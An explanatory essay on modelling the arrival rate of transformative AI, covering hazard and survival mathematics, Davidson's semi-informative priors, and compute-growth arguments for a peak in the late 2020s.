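# The arrival rate of transformative AI: is it highest in the 2020s or spread over later decades?

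## What it means to give transformative AI an arrival rate

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, so many forecasters treat its arrival the way statisticians treat the failure of a machine or the death of a patient, as an event that could come in any year. The arrival rate, or hazard rate, usually written λ (lambda), is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Forecasters disagree about how high this rate is and how it changes over time. Some think it is unusually high in the late 2020s, and others think it is low enough to leave most of the probability for later decades.

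People also forecast a "singularity", a period in which AI-driven progress becomes so fast that the world changes beyond recognition within years. In growth mathematics, the same word means the date at which a curve reaches infinity. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population and got Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts this result and presents a model of AI research in which improvements arrive after random waits. Each improvement raises capability, and higher capability shortens the next wait on average, so every run of the model reaches infinity at a different time. The paper presents its figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts, but the model produces a spread of dates, as an arrival rate does.

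### Which event?

An arrival rate is meaningless without a definition of what is arriving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines transformative AI by comparison with the industrial revolution. According to Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, most people who encountered this definition underestimated how large a change it requires, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment across recorded history and found that the change following the industrial revolution was much larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

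Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a level of ability that a machine could reach without having changed the world. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* defines it as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. Without the limit on cost, AGI could arrive earlier, as a program too expensive for anyone to use.

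Other forecasters prefer thresholds that are easier to check. In *AI Timelines*, a written debate he hosted in 2023, Habryka asked Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in what year AI systems could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, and in what year humanity or its descendants will use 1,000 times as much energy as now. Software could meet the remote-work threshold before any employer bought it, but meeting the energy threshold requires building an enormous amount of hardware. Habryka thought neither was close to a perfect measure.

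In the comments under *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo drew even finer distinctions. He expected remote tasks to become automatable first, then AI to become able to overpower humanity, and then nearly all tasks, including physical ones, to become automatable, possibly all within one month. Actually automating those tasks would take longer.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines transformative AI by its effects. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he counts AI as transformative once it could take over from humanity if misaligned, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress, or "something like that". He chose this threshold because plans that mature after it are likely to be disrupted. He acknowledges that none of these terms is precise, and compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can see that their path goes through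 the cloud, but once they are in the haze they can't name the step at which they entered it. A model with a single moment of arrival ignores this imprecision, which matters little when the event is decades away but more when it is close.

The choice of threshold can change the estimated date by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every *occupation* would be fully automatable in the same sense. The aggregate answers reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although the dates should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The answers reached 10% in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations.

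Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so wide. The occupations question followed questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and some people may have answered about adoption despite being told to consider only feasibility. The question format also affected the tasks answer. Researchers who gave years for fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

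A shared definition of transformative AI would settle only part of the disagreement about timing. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. They find that confusion among these targets explains some of the disagreement. But people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

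### A steady rate

The standard model for events at random times, such as radioactive decays, is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a given average rate. At a rate of λ per year, an average of λt events occur in t years. For transformative AI, only the first event counts, because the conditions the rate described no longer hold after it, and it is unclear what a second arrival would be.

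So the quantity to work out is the chance that no event has happened by a given date, which statisticians call the survival probability. Cut the t years into n short slices. The chance of getting through one slice without an arrival is about 1 − λt/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself n times. As the slices shrink, the product settles at

S(t) = e^(−λt)

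where e is about 2.718. The median arrival time is the point at which S(t) has fallen to one half. That happens after ln 2/λ years, or roughly 0.69 divided by the rate.

If transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it doesn't arrive in ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that it arrives within the decade. Adding 5% ten times would give 50%, which is too high because each year's 5% applies only if transformative AI hasn't already arrived. The median arrival time is 13.5 years. At 20% a year, the median drops to about three years and the chance of arrival within ten years rises to 89%. Because λ is an instantaneous rate, a 5% chance over a whole year corresponds to a λ of 0.051, which is only slightly different from 0.05.

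The range around the median is wide. At 5% a year, arrival has a one-in-ten chance of coming within about two years and a one-in-ten chance of taking more than 45.

The formula can also convert a median into a rate. In the 2023 debate, the medians for the remote-work threshold were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil, which correspond to steady yearly chances of about 16%, 5% and 1.7%. None of the three was proposing a steady rate, so these are crude equivalents, but the highest is nearly ten times the lowest. For the survey of AI researchers, the formula gives a little under 3% a year for tasks and about 0.75% for occupations. Each of these two rates roughly matches both the survey's 10% and 50% dates, although two points are weak evidence for the shape of a curve.

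In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord applies the same mathematics to AI agents working through long tasks. If an agent has a constant hazard rate of failure during a task, its chance of success declines exponentially with the task's length. The median then becomes a half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of that. Because the hazard rate here applies over the length of a task, the model gives no arrival date for transformative AI.

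### The rate in a year and the probability of that year

People constantly mix up two numbers, the rate in a given year and the probability that arrival falls in that year. The rate assumes that nothing has happened before the year begins. The probability makes no such assumption, so it has to shrink as earlier years use up the total. With a steady chance of 20% a year the numbers go like this:

| Year | Chance of no arrival before this year | Chance of arrival this year, given none before | Probability that arrival falls in this year |
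|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| 3 | 64% | 20% | 12.8% |
| 4 | 51.2% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 41% | 20% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 13.4% | 20% | 2.7% |

The values in the last column fall by a fifth each year even though the arrival rate is constant. A forecast can therefore give 2027 more probability than 2035 just because 2027 comes earlier, even if the arrival rate is the same in both years.

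The arrival rate, meaning the chance of arrival in a year if it hasn't happened already, can rise while the overall probability of arrival in that year falls. If the rate starts at 5% and rises by five points each year, the probability that arrival falls in a given year climbs to 14.5% in years four and five. It then drops to 13% in year six and below 11% in year seven, when the rate is 35%. After a year at 20%, the next year's rate has to exceed 25% for arrival to be more likely in that year than in the one before.

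So a forecaster's curve generally doesn't peak in the year when the rate is highest. According to the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then and a median of 2030. The curve's decline after 2028 doesn't by itself mean that he expects the rate to fall.

Even people who think about AGI timelines for fun can get the arrival rate wrong. In a forum thread, *What's a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?*, one commenter wrote that the probability of AGI is growing exponentially. Another pointed out that a cumulative probability can't grow exponentially forever because it can't exceed 100%, and suggested fixing the claim by dividing the growth in probability by the probability accumulated so far. The growth should instead be divided by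 the probability that AGI has not yet arrived. If the cumulative probability is 1% and grows by one percentage point over the next year, the commenter's method gives a rate of 100% a year, while the correct rate is about 1%.

### A rate that changes

If the rate varies, the product λt gives way to the rate added up over time:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds)

The integral is a running total of the rate, and the chance of arrival by a given date depends only on that total. The median comes when the total reaches 0.69, so three years at a rate of 0.1 and two at 0.2, which make 0.7, end just past it. A forecast of "40% within ten years" is equally consistent with ten years at about 0.05 and with two years at 0.2 followed by eight at little more than 0.01. We can therefore infer very little about the rate in any particular year from a single probability by a single date. If the total levels off instead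 of growing without limit, the survival probability also levels off, at the chance that the event never happens. Davidson's central estimate, for example, starts with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible.

The commenter who made the exponential claim had in mind a rate that changes in proportion to available computing power, which grows according to Moore's law. He argued that in this model, the cumulative chance reaches 99% very soon after it reaches 50%. This follows from the formula, because the total has to grow from 0.69 to 4.6, which takes fewer than three doublings, or about five and a half years if computing power doubles every two years. But his conclusion depends entirely on the rate being proportional to computing power, which may not be true.

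If the arrival rate changes over time, it can also be highest in the 2020s even though most of the probability lies in later decades. Suppose the yearly chance of arrival is 8% from 2027 through 2029 and 4% in every year after that. The chance of arrival before 2030 is then only 22%, and the median arrival date falls late in 2040.

### Does waiting bring it closer?

If the arrival rate is steady and known, the time already spent waiting has no effect on the time still to come. Suppose the yearly chance is 5%. The median wait is 13.5 years at the start, and it is still 13.5 years after a decade with no arrival. Mathematicians call this property memorylessness and write it as P(T > s + t | T > s) = P(T > t), where T is the arrival time. A radioactive atom has this property because it does not wear out.

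Almost no forecaster believes that transformative AI has a constant arrival rate, though Davidson's model comes close to assuming one. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, an illustrated guide to the model, describes each calendar year as a trial at building AGI with a constant probability p of success. A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that this implies "we are in exactly the same state" after every failed trial, which the reader called "obvious nonsense". The reader also asked what anyone would learn about reality if a trusted oracle announced that the model was correct and p was 0.5.

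This objection is fair if p is known, but in Davidson's model p is constant and *unknown*. Each year without AGI is slight evidence that p is small, so the forecaster's estimate of p falls a little even though p stays constant. Davidson concedes that the trials are not literally real. He defends the model by the range of answers it gives for how much time, research or computing power AGI will take, which can be sensible whether or not anything like a trial exists.

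A model with a steady rate omits the effects of accumulating research and improving computers, at least when each trial is a year. Both should push the rate up. If several separate steps remain, the rate starts low and climbs as researchers complete them. A steady rate is best treated as a baseline, and a forecaster who departs from it should be able to explain why.

Even a model of runaway acceleration can have a property similar to memorylessness. In Li and colleagues' model, the time remaining before the explosion, measured in units of the current average wait between improvements, has the same distribution at every moment. As the explosion gets nearer in calendar time, uncertainty about the remaining wait shrinks only in proportion to the wait.

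### Whose rate is it?

For a radioactive atom, λ is a property of the nucleus, and a physicist can measure it by counting decays in a sample. There is only one transition to transformative AI, so its rate can't be measured this way. Davidson describes his probabilities as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances", and the same is true of any λ that a forecaster assigns to AI. Two people can hold rates of 2% and 20% without either having made a measurement error, and one person can double her rate overnight after reading about a new result.

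Degrees of belief still have to be consistent with one another. If one threshold must be passed before another, the probability of reaching the second by a given date cannot exceed the probability of reaching the first by that date. Degrees of belief also have to change in the direction the evidence supports.

Nobody can yet check which forecasters give accurate arrival rates. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. A weather forecaster can check a 5% chance of rain against hundreds of days, but someone who gives transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving each year has at most one arrival to check it against, possibly decades from now.

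## Estimating the rate from the years without success

AI researchers have been trying to build a machine as capable as a person since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and so far they have failed. Even if you knew only the number of years without AGI, and had no opinion about how close today's systems are or what remains to be done, you could infer something about the arrival rate. If the rate were high, AGI would probably have arrived by now.

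Davidson quantified this idea in his 2021 report. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and was told once a year how many AI researchers there were, how much computing power they used, and that nobody had built AGI yet. He then asked what probability this person should have given to AGI in 2021. Most of his estimates are for the probability of AGI by the end of 2036, given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020. He chose 2036 because Karnofsky had said in 2016 that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

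### Laplace's rule of succession

The obvious estimate of a yearly chance, successes divided by years, is zero whenever there have been no successes, however short the record. A single year of AI research without AGI would therefore imply that AGI was impossible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace ran into the same difficulty with sunrises. If all you know about the universe is that the sun has risen on each of the last three days, dividing sunrises by days makes a fourth sunrise certain.

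Laplace assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance p of success, and that before any trials every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of each observation: multiply the weight on each value of p by the probability that this value gave to what happened. A year without AGI multiplies the weight by 1 − p. After n such years the factor is (1 − p)ⁿ, which nearly wipes out the high values. The average of what remains is the chance that the next year succeeds:

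E(p) = ∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

This is easy to remember if you imagine one success and one failure, which Davidson calls "virtual" observations, before the real record starts. After n real failures, there is then one success in n + 2 observations.

He counts 64 failed years up to 2020, so the chance for 2021 is 1/66, or about 1.5%. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance of getting through all 16 years to 2036 without AGI is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or 80%. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

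This 20% is hard to take seriously, because at the time of the Dartmouth workshop the same rule would have given a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The early predictions also depend on how long each trial is. The chance within ten years is 99% with monthly trials and 83% with two-year trials. By 2020 the trial length no longer matters much, and monthly trials still give 20% by 2036. The excess optimism does matter, because under Laplace's rule the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived so far, whereas anyone familiar with ambitious research projects would have had doubts from the start.

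### Starting from longer odds

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose the starting odds. Call the first-trial probability 1/X. Laplace's rule has one virtual success in two observations, and here there is one in X. Adding n real failures makes it one in X + n:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(X + n)

Calculus gives the same answer. Replace Laplace's flat starting belief with one proportional to (1 − p)^(X−2), which has an average of 1/X. The failures raise the exponent by n, and the average becomes 1/(X + n). Multiplying the yearly chances of failure together, with the same cancelling as before, gives the chance of at least one success in the next m trials:

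m/(X + n + m − 1)

With X = 300, the chance by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. With X = 2, the formula reduces to Laplace's rule and gives 16/81, or 20%.

| First-trial probability | Chance in 2021, after 64 failures | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

Under Laplace's rule, the 64 failures cut the chance of success in the next year from 1/2 to 1/66, but a starting chance of 1/300 falls only to 1/364. If you always thought AGI would be hard, you learn little from decades of failure because you roughly expected them. Davidson uses this to argue against the common claim that AGI is very unlikely to come soon because people have been trying for so long. In his framework, failure alone can't justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. To go lower, you need to have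 believed before 1956 that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on X, which Davidson chose by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. He most trusts the comparison with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, his conservative reading is a 25% chance of success within a century of effort, which corresponds to 1/300. His optimistic reading is 50% within 50 years, or about 1/50.

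His other comparisons mostly set upper limits. Very few technologies have transformed work and society, and if we count two in history, AGI's starting chance should be below 1/130. Scientific fields are also pursuing other potentially transformative technologies. If each had a starting chance much above 1/100, we should expect implausibly many transformations per decade. The research project AI Impacts also found that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. Davidson considers this his best data but his least relevant comparison, since proving a conjecture probably isn't much like building AGI.

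Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single estimate, and described all four arguments as "fairly weak". Reviewers proposed other comparisons, including turning lead into gold, flying to the moon, and the long gap between Charles Babbage's designs and working computers. Davidson lists these without working out what they imply.

### How much each failure counts, and from when

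A forecaster also has to decide how quickly failure should change her mind. Davidson controls this with the number of virtual successes, v, which changes the formula to

E(p) = 1/(X + n/v)

If the estimated annual chance of AGI starts at 1/100, 50 years of failure lower it to 1/150 with one virtual success (v = 1). With v = 0.1 it falls to 1/600, which would suit someone who thinks AGI is either easy or nearly impossible, so that a few decades would settle the question. With v = 10 it falls only to 1/105. As v grows without limit, failures stop affecting the estimate and the model approaches a constant, known rate. Davidson thinks values of v between 0.5 and 1 give sensible updates. The choice within that range makes little difference at X = 300, where the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.6% with v = 0.5 and 4.2% with v = 1.

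The starting date matters more if you were optimistic to begin with. One alternative to 1956 is 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy computing power comparable to the brain's. Starting in 2000 raises the chance by 2036 from 8.9% to 12% at X = 100, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% at X = 300.

People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting from then lowers the estimate to about 0.2%, but only if a year in ancient Egypt was as good a chance to build AGI as 2020. Davidson instead weights each year by its population, economic growth or technological progress. The roughly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as between 139 and 220 trials, and the estimate at X = 300 rises back to about 3%.

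### Counting growth instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far and, separately, as a 1% increase in the most computing power ever used to develop an AI system.

Davidson counts percentage increases in effort because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI will need. If each researcher-year had the same chance of success and the field kept growing exponentially, nearly all the probability would fall within a period of about 20 years, which he considers far too confident.

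A standard economic model of research points the same way. In this model the level of technology A grows at the rate

dA/dt = δLA^φ

where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders new progress. If φ is below 1, as the historical data suggest, the solution is A = kR^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total researcher-years so far and k is another constant. Each 1% added to R then raises A by the same percentage. If each percentage step in technology has the same chance of reaching AGI, so does each 1% of added research.

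A field that grows at a steady percentage gets the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more. Davidson assumed that his calendar-year odds suited a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. Peer-reviewed AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, so AI gets roughly two and a half times as many trials per year as the typical field. That makes about 160 failed trials up to 2020 and 40 more trials by 2036. The formula then gives 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8%, compared with 4% when each trial is a calendar year. The estimate about doubles, rather than rising two and a half times, because faster growth in the past also means more failures.

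This also limits the estimate. Sixteen of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036 come after 2020, so if the field grows at a steady rate, however fast, the chance by 2036 can't exceed 16/80, or 20%. The chance can be higher only if growth speeds up after 2020 or the count starts later than 1956.

Davidson's computing-power versions do both. By his figures, computing became 11 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) cheaper between 1956 and 2020, while spending on the largest project rose from a notional $1 to about $4.6 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Together, these changes increased the computing power that the largest project could buy by nearly 18 orders of magnitude in 64 years. For the next 16 years, he assumed that prices would fall another hundredfold and that spending would reach either $100 million or $100 billion. The cheaper case adds about 3.3 orders of magnitude. The expensive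 one adds about 6.3, a faster pace than before 2020. With his central odds, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% in the cheaper case and 13% in the expensive one.

Other versions start the count late, on the view that AGI was out of reach until AI systems could use about as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks. GPT-3 used roughly 300 times that amount, so few trials have failed yet, and those failures lower the estimate only a little. One such version adds an upper end 20 orders of magnitude above the starting point, the estimated computation in all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Davidson spreads 80% of the probability evenly across those orders of magnitude and gets a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 with low spending and 29% with high spending. In this version, failure makes the next order of magnitude *more* likely to succeed, because fewer remain. Whether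 years without success should lower or raise your estimate therefore depends partly on whether you think there is a point by which AGI must almost certainly have arrived.

His results for the chance of AGI by 2036 are:

| What counts as a trial | Low odds | Central odds | High odds | High odds, late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
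| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central and high figures for computing power already give half their weight to a late start, so the definition of a trial is not the only difference between the rows.

Davidson combined them by putting 30% of his initial belief on each definition and 10% on AGI being impossible, weights he says he chose by intuition. This gives an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His most sceptical inputs give 1% and 5%, and his most aggressive give 18% and 35%.

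This forecast gives an 8% chance of AGI over the 16 years to 2036, or about 0.5% a year. Reaching 20% by 2100 then takes only about 0.2% a year. Part of the drop comes from the forecast's assumption that growth slows after 2036, with the number of researchers growing at 4% a year instead of 11% and spending on computing power staying flat at $1 billion. So the arrival rate is somewhat higher in the decades just after 2020, but most of the probability is still on AGI arriving much later or never. *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* gives a 10% chance by about 2044 and a median after 2100.

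### Why the expected rate falls

The rest of the drop comes from learning, and you can see how it works with just two possible rates. Say you think there is a 50% chance that the arrival rate is 20% a year and a 50% chance that it is 2% a year. The expected chance for the first year is the average, 11%. Now five years pass and nothing happens. If the rate was 20%, the probability of five quiet years was 0.8⁵, or 33%. If it was 2%, the probability was 0.98⁵, or 90%. Your belief in the high rate should therefore fall to

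0.33/(0.33 + 0.90) ≈ 27%

and the expected chance for the next year becomes 0.27 × 20% + 0.73 × 2%, or about 7%.

| Years without arrival | Belief in the 20% rate | Expected chance next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% |
| 1 | 45% | 10% |
| 5 | 27% | 7% |
| 10 | 12% | 4% |
| 20 | 2% | 2% |

The true rate stays the same throughout. But the forecaster's estimate of the rate for each coming year, given no arrival before it, is highest for the first year and falls after that. A forecast can therefore have its highest arrival rate in the late 2020s simply because the forecaster is unsure whether AGI is close or far away, even if nothing is special about those years.

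Uncertainty about the rate also makes a long wait more likely. If the rate is known to be 11% a year, the median wait is about six years and the chance of no arrival in 50 years is 0.3%. With the 50–50 split, the median is over eight years and that chance rises to 18%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the rate is 2%.

Years without transformative AI count against a high arrival rate only if the rate was supposed to be high in those years. Someone who expects almost no chance of arrival until AI can run a research project on its own, and a 20% chance each year after that, learns very little from the years before AI reaches that point.

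Davidson applies the same reasoning to his competing models. Suppose you started in 1956 with equal belief in first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020, your belief in 1/10 should have dropped to about 7% and your belief in 1/1000 risen to 56%. If you leave the three beliefs equal, you get a 9.5% chance of AGI by 2036 instead of 5.4%. Your probabilities also contradict one another, so someone could sell you a set of bets you were certain to lose money on overall.

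Years without success also raise the probability that AGI can't be built at all. If that probability starts at 20%, it rises to only 23% by 2020 with a first-trial probability of 1/300, but to 67% with a first-trial probability of 1/10. Davidson treats the 67% result as a reason to reject high first-trial probabilities, since 64 years of failure shouldn't convince anyone that AGI is probably impossible.

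### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the first-trial probability, chosen at the start, largely determines the result. Raising it from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the calendar-year estimate from 1.5% to 8.9%, and there are only weak analogies for choosing between the two values. Davidson accepts this, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. He argues that the range still rules out some estimates, and that a forecaster who wants a lower one must at least say what she would have believed in 1956.

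The economist Hanson (2020) began *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* by remarking that better mathematical papers state their assumptions in the abstract and introduction instead of making readers dig for them. The assumption that matters most here is the first-trial probability, as Davidson says in his summary.

Another academic reviewer objected to using a single probability at all. You would put the chance of heads at one half whether you knew a coin was fair or knew nothing about its bias, even though you know much more in the first case. After ten tails in a row, you would still give the fair coin one half, while Laplace's rule would give the unknown coin 1/12. Davidson's framework preserves this difference in its virtual observations, but the difference is lost when the report reduces its result to "8% by 2036", and readers who remember only the 8% will think it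 is firmer than it is.

Davidson discussed the objection that AI research isn't really a series of trials at length in his reply to a review by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. One of his practical answers is to start the count later, for example in 1966 if you think the first ten years had no chance of success.

He also built a version in which AGI needs several independent achievements. The yearly chance then starts near zero, climbs for decades and slowly declines. With the chance of success in the first 100 years held fixed, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because a lower chance in the early years has to be offset by a higher chance in later ones.

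That reply holds only for someone who doesn't know how many achievements are left. If three independent ones are known to be missing after 64 years, even Laplace's generous starting odds give only a 0.8% chance of achieving all three by 2036. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can tell how much remains, and the report excludes evidence on that question.

Davidson also argues that the choice of mathematical model hardly matters. If you keep the same views about AGI's difficulty, the failures so far and the growth of inputs, he expects any reasonable alternative to change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive. The one exception he could think of was a model that treated 2020 to 2036 as a period of unusually high or low probability, which he thought unreasonable for someone so uncertain. But people who say the rate is unusually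 high in the late 2020s are making that kind of claim. His method can't test it, because the growth in inputs is the only part of their evidence that it uses.

Readers of the report also can't check how well the method works on other technologies. Davidson suggested listing what people in 1920 expected to be the big developments of the century and seeing how his approach would have done, but he left that for future research.

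### The estimate after 2025

The person in isolation never sees an AI system, and in 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term numbers too high, because AI was still far from matching people at being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. He suggested that anyone confident that AGI wouldn't arrive in the next few years could run the model as if 2025 had passed without it. That lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

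AGI in his sense did not arrive by the end of 2025, so his model now gives a 4.6% probability that it will arrive in the 11 years from 2026 to 2036. Most of the reduction comes from the shorter period, since 11 years at the original average of about 0.5% a year would give roughly 5.6%. Only the last percentage point or so comes from a lower estimate of the rate.

The model's treatment of those five years shows why it gives a historical prior and not a current forecast. In the calendar-year version with X = 300, the chance for the next year went from 1/364 to 1/369. It would have fallen by the same amount if AI systems hadn't improved at all between 2021 and 2025, but they got much better, including at writing and at parts of scientific research, two of the four areas on Davidson's list. Current AI systems give much less reason than those of 2021 did to go below his estimate for the next few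 years.

Using growth in computing power instead of years to count failures doesn't fix this. The computing power behind the largest systems has kept growing fast, and none of those systems was AGI. The model therefore treats every 1% of that growth as another failure, no matter how much more the newer systems can do.

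## Why the rate could peak while computing power grows fast

You can have a view on when transformative AI is most likely to arrive even if you don't know how much computing power it needs. Since about 2010, AI developers have increased the computing power behind their systems much faster than before, and many forecasters expect this growth to slow around 2030. If any level of computing power could turn out to be enough, transformative AI is more likely to arrive in a year of fast growth, because developers reach more new levels that year.

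People usually make the argument in terms of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If researchers learn to train the same model with a third of the calculations, effective compute triples without any new chips. Davidson's computing-power trials used a similar idea, but the case for a peak depends on a forecast that growth will soon slow.

### An example with twelve orders of magnitude

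Suppose transformative AI needs somewhere between today's effective compute and a trillion times as much, and each of the 12 orders of magnitude in that range is equally likely to contain the amount needed. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates, in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026), that each year training runs use about 4 times as much computing power and better algorithms make that power go 3 times further. Effective compute, which combines the two, therefore grows about 12 times a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude.

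The first year covers 1.08 of the 12 orders, so the chance of arrival is 1.08/12, or 9%. If nothing happens, 10.92 orders remain and the next year's chance is 1.08/10.92. In general,

arrival rate in a year = orders of magnitude covered that year ÷ orders remaining at its start

Now let growth drop to 2x a year after four years. Doubling covers only 0.30 orders.

| Year | Growth in effective compute | Orders remaining at start | Arrival rate | Probability that arrival falls in this year |
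|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12x | 12.0 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 2028 | 12x | 10.9 | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 2029 | 12x | 9.8 | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| 2030 | 12x | 8.8 | 12.3% | 9.0% |
| 2031 | 2x | 7.7 | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| 2032 | 2x | 7.4 | 4.1% | 2.5% |

The rate peaks in 2030 and then falls by more than two-thirds in one year. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is only 36%, and the median arrival year is 2036.

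The first-year rate falls as the range widens, from 18% with 6 orders of magnitude remaining to 5.4% with 20. Nobody knows the right width, so the 9% is an illustration.

### Who makes the argument

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the long-term effects of AI, made this argument in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He started from Epoch AI's data on the computing power used by machine learning systems since the early 1950s. It had grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude, with only a little over half of that growth coming before 2010. Developers were passing the levels of computing power that AI might require about four times as fast as they had for most of the field's history, which he said made this "a period with a very elevated chance of AI per year".

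Shulman also needed a lower and an upper limit on the computation AGI might require. Early AI researchers had about as much computation as a fruit fly uses in a minute, and he thought AGI was very unlikely at that level. He also found it implausible that people would need as much computation as evolution used, because evolution wastefully produces the same fatal mutations over and over, while gradient descent, the standard training method, works out which small change would improve each part of a network. He would spread his belief roughly evenly between those limits, and he estimated that the current scale-up would cover about half the remaining distance in ten years or so. About half his probability of AGI then falls in those years, assuming people ever build it. Spread evenly, that is five percentage points a year, and the rate climbs from 5% to 9% over the decade as the remaining probability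 shrinks.

He treats this only as a starting point. He said that in 2005 he would have lowered his probability for the next five or ten years because nothing looked close to AGI. By 2023 he thought the rapid progress of language models supported the high rate.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a blunter version of the argument in 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He used to distrust short timelines because he thought putting so much probability on one's own decade was a classic mistake. He changed his mind after deciding that people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of over years. In the best decades of Moore's law, computing power grew by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by about 5 orders of magnitude in the four years after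 GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and by more than 10 over the 2020s.

He thinks most of this growth can happen only once. Companies can raise their spending from a million dollars on a model to $100 billion or even $1 trillion on a computing cluster, but after that their budgets can't grow much faster than the economy. Chip designers can switch from general-purpose chips to fully specialised ones and from high-precision to low-precision arithmetic, but then those gains are used up. Algorithms are harder to predict, but he expects progress to slow once most of the talented people who could work on AI already do.

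Aschenbrenner called this passage "this decade or bust", but he claims less than that in it. He accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the median date, and says only that the single most likely year should be late in this decade or thereabouts. He also allows for "a long, slow slog" if the scale-up fails.

80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion with more recent evidence. It defines AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, and expects that either AGI will arrive by around 2030 or progress will slow significantly. It thinks current growth can continue until at least 2028. If AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by 2028–2032, "the annual probability of its discovery decreases substantially".

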